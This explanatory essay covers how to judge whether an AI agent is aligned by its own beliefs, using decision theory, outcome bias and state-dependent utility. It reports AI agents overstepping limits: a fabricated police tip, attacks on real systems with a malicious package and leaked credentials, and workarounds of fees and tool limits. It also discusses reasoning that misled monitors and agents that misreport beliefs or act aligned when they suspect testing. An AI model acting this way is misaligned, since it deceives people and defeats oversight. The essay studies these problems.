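# Verifying that an AI system is aligned by its own beliefs when those beliefs cannot be observed

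## What it means to be aligned by one's own beliefs

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what the people they work for want. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long studied the closely related principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives authority to an agent whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that AI researchers increasingly use this framework. The AI system is the agent, and the principal is whoever it should serve, whether one user, a company or a larger group.

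An agent acts on its beliefs, and beliefs can be wrong. If a doctor prescribes a drug that harms a patient, the doctor may have had bad luck, misjudged the case, or taken money from the manufacturer. An investigator couldn't tell which from the injury alone. Harm caused by an AI system could likewise come from bad luck, bad judgment, or bad motives, and nobody can directly and reliably observe what the system believes. This matters because, under one influential definition of alignment, whether a system is aligned depends on its beliefs.

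### Trying to do what the principal wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He used the more specific name *intent alignment* for this property in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan.

In Christiano's example, A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts A as aligned, because A was trying to do what H wants and merely had a false belief about what that was. This is the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants", on which A aims at whatever H wants, under that description. On the *de re* reading, A would have to be trying to get the particular thing H wants, oranges, and it wasn't. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), explains that the *de dicto* reading requires more than a shared goal. Two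 parties who both want as many apples as possible are not intent aligned with each other just because they share that goal. An intent-aligned system needs something like a hypothesis about what H wants, and it has to act on that hypothesis.

The definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. Christiano allows that it might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about H would make it more helpful without making it more aligned.

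Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He argues that a system is not necessarily trying to achieve the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he points out, yet it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it. Three years later, Kenton and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Alignment of Language Agents* that researchers still did not know how to express an AI agent's intent mathematically.

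### The agent's probabilities and the principal's values

Decision theory can make this more precise. An agent's *credence* in a claim is the probability the agent assigns to it. An outcome's *utility* for somebody is a number that measures how good it is for them. An act's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

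Ordinarily the probabilities and the utilities both belong to whoever is choosing. Belief-relative alignment splits them between two parties. An agent A is aligned with a principal H, in this sense, if A takes the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_s P_A(s)\,U_H(a,s)$$

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, P_A(s) is A's credence that *s* is the actual state, and U_H(a, s) is the value for H of action *a* in state *s*. The sum does not depend on which state is actual or on what A ought to have believed.

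The apples fit this formula once H's tastes count as part of the state of the world. Suppose the right fruit is worth 1 to H and the wrong fruit 0, and A has credence 0.8 that H likes apples. Buying apples then has an expected value of 0.8 and buying oranges 0.2. If A phones H first, it will buy the right fruit, but annoying H subtracts 0.1. Asking is therefore worth 0.9, so A should ask. If A's credence were 0.95, it should buy the apples without asking. Christiano describes the same trade-off without numbers, saying that an aligned system decides whether to ask using its best guesses about how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

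The formula above is best taken as a criterion for a system's choices. It may seem doubtful that any real system does such sums, but a system meets the criterion if its choices match the results, whether it gets there by calculation or by trained habit. Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute over utilitarianism, whose critics complain that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. Some utilitarians respond by moving to expected utility, but Fred Feldman argues that this does not answer the objection. Another response, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, is to separate a criterion from a decision procedure, just as the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers do not calculate forces before they swing.

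The harder question is why the probabilities should be A's. In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski imagines a plan that looks very good on the AI's beliefs and very bad on the humans' beliefs, with no time to find out who is right. A system that maximises human utility by its own beliefs carries out the plan. A system that works from human beliefs doesn't, and Demski thinks this is what people would want from a helper. A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, who has no idea that it knows them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the owner has reason to want the ticket only if the owner thinks the AI's beliefs about lotteries are reliable. Both have a point, and their cases differ in whether the principal has grounds to trust the AI's beliefs. Working from human beliefs therefore still requires finding out what the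 AI system believes.

### One treatment, three agents

For example, an AI agent might have to choose between two treatments for a patient, who is its principal. Treatment A is worth 1 if the patient tolerates it and 0 if not, while treatment B is worth 0.7 either way. If the agent's credence that the patient will tolerate A is *p*, the expected value of A is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. An aligned agent therefore picks A only if *p* is at least 0.7.

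Now suppose that three agents, each with a patient of its own, all pick A.

The unlucky agent has a credence of 0.9 that its patient will tolerate the treatment, and the evidence supports that credence. The patient is among the one in ten who cannot tolerate it, and is harmed.

The mistaken agent also has a credence of 0.9, but the evidence supports only 0.5. Perhaps it misread a laboratory result. Its patient comes to harm as well.

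The disloyal agent has a credence of 0.5, as the evidence warrants. It calculates that treatment B is better for the patient by 0.2. It picks A anyway, for example because the maker of A pays it for every prescription, and its patient does well.

| Agent | Its credence | Credence the evidence supports | Patient | Judged by the result | Judged by the evidence | Judged by its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
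| Unlucky | 0.9 | 0.9 | harmed | fails | passes | passes |
| Mistaken | 0.9 | 0.5 | harmed | fails | fails | passes |
| Disloyal | 0.5 | 0.5 | does well | passes | fails | fails |

If we judge the three agents by results, we approve of the disloyal one and condemn the other two, which is the opposite of what we would conclude if we judged them by their own beliefs.

A longer record can show that an agent was unlucky, but it can't distinguish a mistaken agent from a disloyal one. If each agent treats a hundred patients like its first and chooses treatment A every time, the unlucky agent's patients get a total value of about 90, compared with 70 from treatment B, so the record shows that A was a good choice. The mistaken agent's patients get a total of about 50, when B would have given them 70, and the same is true of the disloyal agent's patients. However long the record grows, these two agents'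 results are the same, even though only the mistaken agent was trying to help.

Moral philosophers have terms for the last three columns of the table. *Not knowing everything that matters*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, lays out and criticises Derek Parfit's view that an act can be wrong in several senses. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our actual beliefs were true. In the essay's example, somebody takes candy from a baby for fun and throws it in the dirt, unaware that the candy is poisoned. The thief saves the child's life but still deserves criticism for selfishness,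 and the disloyal agent is in much the same position.

The cases in the encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism show where the labels are imprecise. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. This is bad luck, though some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly and that nobody should blame her. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he wasn't paying attention. Bob's son Don feeds rotten meat to his sister without knowing that it can make people sick. Both make an honest error, and the belief-relative standard treats them alike, even though Bob could easily have known better. This is a real drawback for anyone who wants to hold people responsible for carelessness. Carol, Bob's wife, notices that the meat is rotten but doesn't want to buy more, so she serves it anyway and hopes for the best.

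Carol doesn't want her children to get sick, and the disloyal agent need not wish to harm its principal either. Its intent is bad if it chooses against what it believes to be the principal's interest. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a formal definition of intention, under which an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. If the disloyal agent were guaranteed its fee for treatment B as well, it would no longer have a reason to prefer A, so it intended the fee. Ward and colleagues apply the same test to a robotic surgeon that operates at poor odds on a patient who would certainly die without surgery. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing the death without surgery would not make withholding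 surgery as good for the robot.

### What each standard is good for

A hospital deciding whether to keep using a system should care a great deal about results, since the system's sincerity does little for patients it keeps harming. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that the agent's actions ultimately matter to the principal, although people usually describe alignment in terms of goals. Carlsmith's notion of a "practically aligned" system is similar, because it requires that the system not behave in a misaligned way on any input it will actually receive. The evidence-relative standard suits a developer who wants to know how well a system reasons from the information it has.

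The belief-relative standard is useful for predicting what will happen as the system improves. If the mistaken agent reads the laboratory result more accurately, its credence falls to 0.5 and it switches to treatment B. The disloyal agent already has the right credence, so more knowledge and skill won't change its choice and may help it conceal the reason.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know it would cause harm. In one of their examples of a mistake, medical practitioners often pass on key information by word of mouth, so a system that sees only the digital records may decide badly even though its aims are not at fault. The two problems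 have different remedies, so a developer who takes misalignment for a mistake will choose the wrong ones. Against mistakes, they propose more capable systems, deployment in stages, and automatic checks on each action before it takes effect. Against misalignment, they propose close oversight in training and, in case that fails, monitoring that treats the system as an untrusted insider.

Definitions differ on whether misunderstanding a task counts as misalignment. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists it under "misaligned goals" and gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. Christiano would call that assistant aligned if it was trying to help. OpenAI's grouping makes practical sense because one of its remedies for such goals is for the assistant to ask what the user meant.

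The belief-relative formula is too permissive in some cases. Shah and colleagues describe a system trained to trade stocks, with rewards for profit and penalties whenever its trainers catch it trading on inside information. This training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its fraud to be legitimate. They also describe a city-planning system that fabricates polls and hides complaints, convinced that the residents would agree with its plan if they knew better. If those beliefs are sincere, both systems could satisfy the formula. Shah and colleagues nevertheless classify both as misaligned, because they extend the word "know" to cover the training process as well as the system. This seems right for safety, but it means that an inquiry that finds a sincere belief still has to establish how the system came to hold it.

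A single choice can also satisfy the formula by accident. Suppose the disloyal agent meets a patient for whom its credence is 0.9. It picks treatment A for the fee, but an aligned agent would also have picked A. Alignment depends on whether the agent would have picked B if its credence had been below 0.7.

### Four kinds of evidence

To apply the standard, one needs to know the agent's credence and have some idea of how its choices depend on that credence. Neither can be observed directly, but there are four possible sources of evidence: results, reports, choices and internal activity.

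The results of an agent's choices are the easiest evidence to collect. They can show that the choices serve the principal badly on average, but not whether the agent is mistaken or disloyal, because either kind of agent could produce the same results.

We can ask the agent for its credence, and its answer is its *reported credence*. The mistaken agent will answer 0.9, but the disloyal agent can give the same answer and has a motive to. Kenton and colleagues argue more generally that asking an AI system what it is trying to do is not enough, because we won't know whether to trust the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to report what it really believes, even where its developers can't check.

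Choices are harder for an agent to fake without giving up something it wants. An observer can vary the stakes and watch where the agent switches. If the value of treatment B rises from 0.7 to 0.95, an aligned agent with a credence of 0.9 should switch to B, while an agent with a large enough fee at stake should stay with A. The probability that best explains such a pattern is the agent's *revealed credence*. The explanation may not be unique, because different combinations of beliefs and aims can produce the same choices.

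The remaining option is to look inside the system. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity, and the probability it outputs is a *decoded credence*. If a probe gave 0.5 for an agent that reported 0.9 and prescribed treatment A, researchers would have serious reason to suspect disloyalty, provided the probe had picked up the belief the agent was acting on and not some other trace of the patient's records.

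## A false police tip: judging an AI agent from its record

Late on 18 July 2026, an AI agent running Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote. It claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It had made all of this up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website didn't describe a perpetrator.

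The model submitted the police tip, which nobody had asked for, during an automated Anthropic test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's account of the rules, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. The rules did not bar it from submitting forms. The tip ended up in spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and homicide investigators never saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

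Anthropic described the case and several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the other cases, Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of what happened, but the impact in Philadelphia was minimal partly because the tip went to spam, which was not the model's doing.

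### What the model took to be true

The tip can't have been an honest mistake about the murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had not been near the street and there was no description for anyone to match. How we judge the model depends on what it expected to happen when it submitted the form. It may have treated the form as practice material and thought a detective was unlikely to read it. Or it may have thought a detective was very likely to read it, and submitted it anyway because the task called for a completed form.

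The model left the name and contact fields empty, as we'd expect if it was writing sample text, but also if it was obeying the ban on personal data. It asked the police to get in touch but gave them no way to do so, which is a little odd and perhaps counts against a serious plan to deceive them. We can't tell from the empty fields whether the model thought the form was live.

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude appeared to be producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", though this view "may change with further analysis". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation fits the models that got around a fee, but it doesn't fit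 the tip well, since nothing was stopping Claude Haiku 4.5 from choosing a different example task.

Anthropic had good reason to be tentative. On 30 July it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret data from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic said at the time that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation.

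In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". The longer investigation found that the models had differed considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly written that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security vendor's database.

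A log of an agent's reasoning is therefore a kind of reported credence, with the same weakness as any other report. Even if Claude Haiku 4.5 had written "this is only an example" just before it submitted the tip, we would still have to ask whether it would have acted differently without that belief.

### Outcome bias

Suppose the tip had reached the homicide unit and detectives had spent a week looking for a man on that street. The model would have made the same decision on the same information, but the incident would almost certainly have seemed worse. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew.

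Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, a set of five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the decision on a scale from 30 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −30 (incorrect and inexcusable).

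The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the ratings should have been the same, but the students gave higher ratings when the outcome was good. In other studies, they also rated the decision-maker as more competent after a good outcome, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. With monetary gambles, they judged a choice to be better if the rejected option did badly. Students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, but then let outcomes affect their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the same bias.

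Professional training does not seem to remove outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. These reviewers were closer to the position of somebody who reviews AI incidents for a living.

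Outcomes do deserve some attention. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information, but real reviewers usually don't, and a bad result may point to something they missed. Suppose half of all agents are careful and cause harm in 5% of cases, while the other half are careless and cause harm in 15%. If a randomly chosen agent causes harm in its first case, the probability that it is careless rises from 50% to 75%. If it causes no harm, the probability falls only to about 47%. One bad result is therefore moderate evidence against an agent, but one good result is almost no evidence in its favor, so the fact that the Philadelphia tip came to nothing should hardly reassure anyone.

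With an AI system, unlike with a doctor, developers can check for luck by putting the same model back in the same situation and letting it choose again. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had broken into third-party systems. In the original run, the model eventually realised that it was on the real internet and immediately stopped its attack, which would probably have impressed anyone who read only that log. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same log, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, and the company concluded that the good ending might have been luck.

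### Reviewing a decision without its result

The obvious remedy is to hide the result from the reviewers. This requires a record made when the agent decides, because both people and models can later reconstruct their reasons to suit what happened. The record needs to contain the evidence the agent had, the options open to it, the probability it gave to each important outcome, and its instructions, and it should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Reviewers then say which option they would have chosen and how bad the agent's choice was, and they learn what happened only after committing to those answers.

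In the Philadelphia case, a reviewer would see the task, the rules, the webpage and the text in the form, but would not learn about the spam filter, the press coverage or the police statement. The reviewer would mainly have to judge whether the agent should press the button, and probably few people would approve, even though the rules did not forbid it. The police seem to have taken a similar view. Bot Mutiny reports that they objected to an AI system presenting invented information as though it came from someone who knew about a homicide, an objection that holds whether or not a detective ever reads the tip.

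Reviewers may still guess the result if a company sends decisions for review only after something has gone wrong. The company should therefore mix in decisions that ended well, preferably from similar tasks, and should not tell reviewers how many of each there are.

Hiding the result does not protect a reviewer from a misleading account by the agent. Anthropic tested whether automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have caught its cybersecurity incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and there was no real harm. A human reviewer who read the same reasoning first might well make the same mistake.

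It would be safer to show reviewers the raw evidence and ask for their own probabilities before showing them what the agent wrote. Anthropic did something similar when it showed copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to interpret these outputs as signs of a real system. The outputs therefore contained evidence that the same model could recognize when it wasn't in the middle of an attack.

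A review of this sort can show that a decision was bad given the evidence. It can show that the decision was bad given the agent's beliefs only if the probabilities in the record are the agent's real credences and the agent acts on them, and a reviewer can't assume either.

### What a hundred decisions can show

Stated probabilities do at least allow a proper test once there are enough decisions. Suppose an agent says before each of 100 cases that the risk of harm is 2%, and harm follows in five of them. It expected two. If the cases are independent and 2% was right every time, the number of harms X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of doing at least this badly is

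$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{100}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{100-k} \approx 0.051$$

So there was about a 5% chance of a record at least this bad even if the agent was right about the risk. The chance that the agent was right is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the agent's figure was to begin with. A company that checked 20 perfectly accurate agents this way should expect about one of them to look this bad.

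The next table compares the 2% that the agent stated with a true risk of 5%.

| Harms in 100 cases | Chance of at least this many if the risk is 2% | Chance of at least this many if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 56% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 38% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 13% |

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis when a result at least as extreme would have a chance below 5% if the hypothesis were true. With five harms, that chance is just above 5%, so it takes six to reject the agent's figure. An agent whose true risk is 5%, two and a half times what it says, would cause six or more harms in only 38% of such records, so it would usually pass.

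More cases give stronger evidence. If the agent causes 50 harms in 1,000 cases, the rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least that many harms at a true risk of 2% is less than one in 100 million. Agents rarely give the same probability every time, and the test can allow for this by using the sum of the stated probabilities as the expected number of harms. Rare disasters are much harder to test for. To rule out a risk of one in 1,000 by the same 5% convention, an observer needs about 3,000 cases in a row without harm, and nobody would want to run that many cases with an agent that might cause a catastrophe.

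The cases are often not independent. Suppose the 100 cases come in 20 groups of five, and the cases in each group share some feature, so that either all five go wrong or none do. Each case still carries the 2% risk in the agent's estimate. But the chance of at least five harms is now the chance that at least one group goes wrong, which is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so a record that looked suspicious is quite ordinary. Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.7. It attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise, and Anthropic found that it almost never questioned its assumption that the company was a permitted target. Counting those runs as four independent misjudgements would exaggerate the evidence.

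Repeated runs are still much better evidence than a single story. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise and, unlike in the earlier incidents, deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 11% to 35%, which is strong evidence that the behaviour was not a fluke. But the frequency doesn't show what the model believed in any of the nine runs.

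Suppose the record is long, the cases are independent, and the test decisively rejects the agent's stated risk of 2%. We know that figure was wrong, but we still can't tell a mistaken agent from a disloyal one any better than we could from results alone. A disloyal agent that believed the risk was 5% could have said 2% so that people would let it continue.

### When the errors all point one way

One reply is that an agent's honest mistakes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If its errors are always in its favour, bad intent starts to look like the better explanation. Auditors and detectives reason this way all the time, and they're often right.

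How much such a pattern proves depends on how honest agents make mistakes. Suppose that one agent in ten is disloyal and that a disloyal agent's errors always favour its own interest, while each error of an honest agent is equally likely to go either way. The chance that ten honest errors would all favour the agent's interest is then one in 1,024. After seeing ten such errors, an observer should put the probability of disloyalty at about 99%.

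But honest errors often have a common cause. A model that learned from data understating a certain risk would understate that risk every time. Suppose half of honest agents have a consistent slant, and half of those slants coincide with the agent's interest. About a quarter of honest agents would produce the same ten errors, so the probability of disloyalty rises only from 10% to about 31%. Ten more errors in the same direction leave it at 31%. The reply is right that one-sided errors are some evidence of motive, but once an observer is confident that the errors are one-sided, more of them add no further evidence.

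A more useful test is to remove the agent's incentive and see whether its errors persist. An agent with bad data will go on understating the risk, while a disloyal agent will have no reason to. Showing the evidence piece by piece to copies of Claude Mythos 5 was a rough version of this test, because the copies had no attack under way to justify. They read the evidence differently, which suggests that the original's errors came from its pursuit of the task and not from a general inability to recognise the real internet. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing.

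This complicates the distinction between lying and error, because a motive can distort a belief as well as a report. Somebody who badly wants to finish a job may sincerely come to think that the safety warning doesn't apply. So Anthropic also edited the evidence in the log and reran the model from there. Clues that the environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to go ahead. Its actions seem to have depended on whether it thought it had permission, which is how an agent with a false belief and tolerable aims ought to behave.

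Even a sincere belief that the environment was simulated might not have excused Claude Mythos 5. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 to Anthropic if the environment is simulated, and that attacking real systems is worth −100. If the model's credence that the environment is real is *p*, carrying on has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, compared with 0 for stopping. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. A model that was 90% sure it was in a simulation should therefore have stopped. The figure of −100 is invented, but any realistic figure would require the model to be very sure before carrying on. In several places, the model responded to signs of the real internet by reasoning, in its chain of thought, that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

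## One prescription with two explanations

We can't tell from an agent's results whether it is mistaken or disloyal, but its choices at different stakes look more promising. Economists and statisticians have inferred people's beliefs from their bets for about a century. But a difference in beliefs can exactly cancel the effect of a difference in aims on an agent's choices.

### Two agents that always agree

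Suppose again that treatment A is worth 1 to a patient who tolerates it and 0 to one who doesn't, while treatment B is worth 0.7 either way. A loyal agent adopts these values, while a callous agent has its own values and different credences.

| Agent | Credence that the patient tolerates A | Value it puts on A (if tolerated, if not) | Value it puts on B (if the patient would tolerate A, if not) | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
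|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Callous | 0.5 | 1.8, 0 | 1.26, 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Both agents prescribe A. The loyal agent does so because it thinks harm is unlikely. The callous agent thinks harm is as likely as not, but gives little weight to the patients A would harm. Such a patient would gain 0.7 from getting B instead, which the callous agent counts as 0.14.

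Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a general recipe for constructing such pairs. Choose any positive weight *w*(s) for each state *s*. Multiply the credence in each state by its weight, and divide by the total, W, so that the new credences add up to 1. Then divide every utility in that state by the same weight:

$$P'(s)=\frac{w(s)\,P(s)}{W},\qquad U'(a,s)=\frac{U(a,s)}{w(s)},\qquad W=\sum_s w(s)\,P(s)$$

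When we work out the new expected utility of an action *a*, the weights cancel:

$$\sum_s P'(s)\,U'(a,s)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

W is the same for every action, so neither the ranking of the actions nor any choice changes. The weights 5/9 and 5 turn the loyal agent into the callous one. They make W equal to 1, so the totals in the table also match.

Changing the stakes doesn't distinguish the two agents. If B is worth *b* to every patient, the callous agent values it at 1.8*b* or 0.2*b*, depending on the patient, and with equal credences these average *b*. Both agents therefore switch to B once *b* passes 0.9. New evidence doesn't distinguish them either, as long as both give it the same weight. Suppose a blood test result is three times as common among patients who can't tolerate A as among those who can. The loyal agent's credence that the patient can tolerate A falls to 0.75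 and the callous agent's to 0.25, and both still prescribe A. If the result is four times as common, the credences fall to about 0.69 and 0.2, and both switch to B.

Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that if someone's choices fit one set of credences that gives every state some probability, they fit every other such set equally well. We could say that everybody who maximises expected utility considers all states equally likely, and explain every difference in their behaviour by what they want.

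It matters which explanation is true, even if the two agents have always made the same choices, because they will choose differently once their credences match. If a large trial shows that half of such patients tolerate A, and both agents accept the result, the loyal agent will switch to B. The callous agent already believed this, so it will go on prescribing A. The difference also matters to anyone who wants the agent's opinion and not just its prescription.

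Choices do reveal something about aims, because re-weighting with positive weights can never reverse a preference within a single state. If the callous agent knew that a patient couldn't tolerate A, it would prescribe B, whereas a rational agent that wanted to harm such patients would prescribe A and so reveal that aim. Baccelli finds it thought-provoking that choices settle how an agent ranks outcomes within each state it treats as possible, but leave its beliefs almost entirely open. Choices also can't show how much the agent cares about one kind of patient compared with another.

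### How decision theorists get a single answer

Textbooks nevertheless describe methods that recover one set of credences from a person's choices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined credences by the odds at which a person would bet. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that their theorem takes the value of money as given and derives the probabilities from it.

Ramsey's own method, which Fishburn covers in a review of such theories, starts from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself. Suppose someone prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't care whether they get A if the proposition is true and B if it is false, or B if it is true and A if it is false. Then their credence in the proposition must be one half. Ramsey could then measure utilities with fifty-fifty gambles, and use those utilities to measure other credences.

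Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) used lotteries with known chances. Suppose a bettor is indifferent between a ticket that wins a prize if a certain horse wins and a ticket with a 30% chance of the same prize. Anscombe and Aumann would conclude that the bettor's credence in the horse winning is 0.3.

This works only if the prize is worth the same to the bettor whether or not the horse wins. Suppose the bettor owns the horse and will be so rich if it wins that the prize will be worth only half as much to them. The same indifference then implies a credence of about 0.46.

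Leonard Savage (1954) started from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming known chances. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proposed several postulates for these preferences. One is that if you prefer one prize to another, you prefer it in every state that makes any difference to your choices. Another is that the event you would rather bet on shouldn't depend on the size of the prize. He proved that anyone who satisfies all the postulates acts as if they had one particular set of credences and a utility for each consequence.

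Karni objects that the credences are unique only by convention. Savage's theorem assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. His postulates don't imply this, and no choice could refute it. The callous agent makes the same choices as the loyal one, so its choices fit the postulates equally well, and the method would assign it a credence of 0.9. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same objection, writing that state-independent utility "cannot be explicated in the language of bets" (quoted in Baccelli).

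### Mr Smith's bets

The standard example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) adds that Mr Smith might be a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion before she decides. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out what he thinks.

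Suppose Mr Smith gives the operation an even chance of success, but would enjoy money only half as much if his wife died. A bet on success is then worth twice as much to him as the same bet on failure. His bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the theorist concludes that he gives the operation a two-thirds chance of success. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he won't pay anything for a bet on failure, and the theorist concludes that he is certain she will live. In both cases, Mrs Smith would get bad advice from an expert whose bets were rational.

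Some forms of this problem can be detected from a person's choices. In another of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, and the utility of money would then be its square root. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event with a probability of 0.1, in which his wife survives, than on her death, which has a probability of 0.5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death. The size of the prize shouldn't change which event he prefers to bet on, so the theorist can see that something is wrong.

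Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes needed a fuller description, such as "$50 and the operation has failed". That takes account of Mr Smith's feelings, but Savage's method also requires him to have, for each prize, preferences about an act that brings that prize in every state. Mr Smith would have to consider an act that brings him $50 and a successful operation even if the operation fails.

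Another remedy is to ask Mr Smith to rank lotteries over these fuller outcomes, with stated chances. His own credences then don't affect the ranking, so it reveals how much money is worth to him in each state. The theorist can use those values to work out his credences from his ordinary bets. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) sets out axioms under which this works. Baccelli thinks any complete solution needs preferences of this kind, but warns that choices can't reveal them. Mr Smith can say he would prefer a lottery in which his wife probably lives to one in which she probably dies, but he never gets to choose how likely she is to live.

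Developers can more easily put an AI system in this position, by giving a model thousands of invented cases with stated odds and seeing what it prescribes. If told that half of such patients tolerate A, a callous agent would choose A and a loyal agent would choose B. But the model's choice shows its values only if it accepts the stated odds and treats the case like a real one. A disloyal agent that suspects it is being tested has reason to answer as a loyal agent would.

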